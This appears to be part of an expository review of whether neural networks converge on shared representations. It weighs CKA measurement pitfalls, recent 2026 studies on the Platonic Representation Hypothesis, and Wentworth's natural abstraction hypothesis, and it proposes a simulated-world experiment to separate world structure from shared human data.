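A common measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. It gives 1 for a perfect match and should give 0 for unrelated networks, but it often doesn't. Suppose each network produces d completely random numbers for each of n inputs. The raw score is then about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this gives:

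| Random numbers per input | CKA between two unrelated sets |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

Larger networks usually produce more numbers per input, so they can appear to converge even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 24-layer networks, that gives 576 chances for a good match by luck.

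Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems by shuffling the captions so that each picture is paired with the wrong one. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, for many such shuffles. A real score counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. They then rescale it so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

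Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a related measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close to each other, but not in the distances between them. This conclusion is weaker than the original hypothesis but compatible with it, since two networks with identical distances would also have identical neighbours.

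*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some large-scale agreement between networks also survives a similar correction. The networks' agreement about which of two inputs is closer to a third held for both nearby and distant inputs, while their agreement about the distances themselves weakened. In the same way, two people might agree that Lyon is closer to Geneva than to Lisbon but disagree about how much closer.

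### Coarse categories and fine details

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce (the paper gives 800), but the networks share less than one neighbour in a hundred. With only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be another vehicle, but with millions, an image network can find a car in the same position while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

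*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. The ten nearest items are about 1 percent of 1,024 but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the test on the larger collection requires much finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues use the same point to support their conclusion. When they increased the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection, the agreement stayed stable. Two image networks, or two text networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the finer test can be passed, although pairs of one image network and one text network fail it.

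More detailed captions didn't close the gap. On a set of labelled photographs, agreement stopped rising once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also ranked every pair of photographs by similarity. Agreement on this ranking between image and text networks was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two image networks. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, it was 83 to 92 percent.

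They also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend, using 55 models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with vision worse than guessing their average agreement. The trend still partly held on two older language tests. They kept the image network fixed, so a better one might raise the limit, though they found the same levelling off with four sizes of one image network.

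These results are stronger evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. His hypothesis requires minds to share concepts such as "car" and "dog", but not to arrange all dogs in the same order. Similarity scores are only indirect evidence for it, though, because two networks can place the same pictures close together without either having a separate variable for "dog".

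### Do networks agree because people made their data?

One possible explanation for why networks agree is that they share human-made data, a human scale of observation and similar designs. Photographers choose what to photograph and how to frame it, using cameras designed for the colours that human eyes can see, and writers describe the same sorts of things in words that suit human needs. An image network and a language model could therefore both learn about cars because people find cars interesting. Combining every available data set would not remove this human influence, since people and their instruments produced all of the data. Networks trained only on protein structures or quantum simulations might settle on quite different summaries.

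There is good evidence that design and data matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the average CKA similarity score between language models was 0.864 with random settings but only 0.612 after training. Because network size can inflate CKA, this result is more useful as evidence against trusting raw scores than as an estimate of how much similarity comes from design.

The pictures used to train a network can also change which features it relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. A standard image network chose it 22 percent of the time, but the same type of network chose it 81 percent of the time after training on pictures with scrambled textures. If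 shape is what makes "cat" a natural category, ordinary training on photographs was not enough for this network to find that category.

An observer's tasks also affect its summary. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses the coordinates of 5,075 cities as data for seven geometric tasks. Networks trained on different tasks represented the cities differently, as a pluralist would expect. Networks trained on several tasks had more similar representations, which supports one of the reasons Huh and colleagues gave for convergence. An observer's interests therefore shape its summary most when it has few interests.

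Even the order of training can leave a lasting difference in networks' representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with the same material in two orders. In one version, the two groups had average accuracies of 98.73 and 98.69 percent, but their representations differed. In the main experiment, the score for this difference was 0.153 after 10,000 training updates and 0.190 in a smaller group of networks trained for 50,000, so further training did not remove it.

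A reader of John Wentworth's 2025 update gives a possible reason for such effects. Training improves a network through small changes, so it can only find solutions it can build up in useful pieces. If a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing until all are in place, training would practically never find it. Two networks that start from different places could therefore each settle on something other than the best available summary.

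Some evidence points the other way. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) cites reports of similar alignment among chemistry models, including models of the forces between atoms, at scales far below those of everyday photographs. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds shared structure between image networks trained on quite different datasets, and between image and language networks. It acknowledges that large language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world is still an open question.

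A deeper difficulty is that agreement between networks doesn't show what they are both representing. If most photographs of cows also show grass, two networks might both group cow pictures by the grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking such correlations for representations of reality, and suggests that studying how networks use their representations in tasks could help.

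### Concepts that depend on the kind of mind

A joke is funny because it amuses people, and a mind that is never amused might have no reason to separate funny jokes from unfunny ones. Koepke and colleagues connect a similar idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world, for example, consists largely of differences in heat. They also quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk.

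Suppose a comedian performs to 200 people. An observer without a sense of humour could still tell whether a joke worked by listening to either half of the audience. Once the observer knows that, one half's laughter gives little further information about the other's, so whether the joke worked is roughly a natural latent over the two halves. But to predict whether the next joke will work, the observer needs a model of what amuses people, which may be much more complicated than the fact that they laughed.

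Human languages divide up emotions such as love differently. *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (Jackson et al., 2019) examined which emotions share a word in 2,474 languages. The patterns varied widely between language families. Some Austronesian languages, for instance, use one word for love and pity. But across families, emotions were more likely to share a word if they were similarly pleasant and intense. People seem to share these broad dimensions more reliably than they share concepts of individual emotions.

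The reader who raised love and humour in reply to John Wentworth's update worried mainly about new cases. What people will value after learning and reflecting more may depend on how their minds work, so a mind built differently could agree with them about every present example and then extend the concept differently. Wentworth had earlier drawn a similar distinction. He gave at least an 85 percent chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure about human values as a whole, partly because values differ between distant cultures.

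He is more confident about concepts that an observer lacks only because of inexperience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but he expects them to recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. This seems right for snow, which anyone can see and touch. The argument is weaker for humour, because more exposure to jokes might never give the observer the reaction that defines the category.

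*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two networks could also converge on the same distinction even though people have no adequate description of it. That agreement would support Wentworth's convergence claim but not his claim that natural summaries are the ones people use.

### The experiment that nobody has run in full

To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the world independently of everything else that networks share. They could write several simulated worlds, so that they know which variables are natural latents in each. They would then train networks with the same or different designs, sensors and goals, choosing the training examples in the same way or in different ways. Finally, they would show all the networks the same test inputs and compare them:

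| | Same designs, sensors, goals and selection of data | Different designs, sensors, goals and selection of data |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | Both explanations predict agreement | Only the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement |
| Different worlds | Only the shared-data explanation predicts agreement | Neither predicts agreement |

The researchers should also check what the networks agree about. If Wentworth is right, networks trained on the same world should share its natural latents more than they share other variables that are equally easy to calculate. Comparisons with shuffled inputs and untrained networks would show how much agreement to expect without learning. Researchers would still have to show that a positive result carries over from small simulations to things like trees, whose natural latents nobody knows in advance.

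Existing studies cover parts of this design. Most large comparisons use the same world and similar data, a case in which both explanations predict agreement. Park's city experiment varies the tasks but keeps the world fixed. Astronomy comes closer to the top right of the table because different instruments can observe the same objects. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) uses astronomical data to compare networks against known physics.

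*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* applies a stricter test than comparing neighbours to 36 networks and four sets of matched observations. A rule that reads a physical quantity from the representations for one survey must also work for another, which is closer to translating a concept between observers. As the title indicates, similar geometry did not guarantee that such a rule would transfer.

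In a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that it had produced no major empirical tests. Wentworth had announced the project almost two years earlier, and had originally developed the theory in order to test the hypothesis. They thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on whether networks learn the same features.

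Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, looking for information that survives at a distance. He said he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. It was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing because of the details he was still working out. He cared more about finding the right answers quickly than about producing results that would persuade a sceptic.

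This is a fair reason to delay a large experiment, since a badly chosen measure can mislead, as CKA did. But private evidence can't settle a claim about all minds, and the delay has continued. The main tests since 2023 have come from research on the Platonic hypothesis. Those tests measure how similar representations are, rather than looking for a particular variable and checking it for mediation and redundancy.

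In his 2025 update, John Wentworth describes the study of trained networks as much more open than the study of physical systems. He wants to find general laws for how networks store patterns from their surroundings, without having to know the patterns first. Researchers could then inspect a network to discover which summaries it had learned. Without such laws, a failed search for a concept is ambiguous, because the network may store the concept in a form that nobody has thought to look for. A successful search can also be ambiguous if it relies on a very flexible alignment map.
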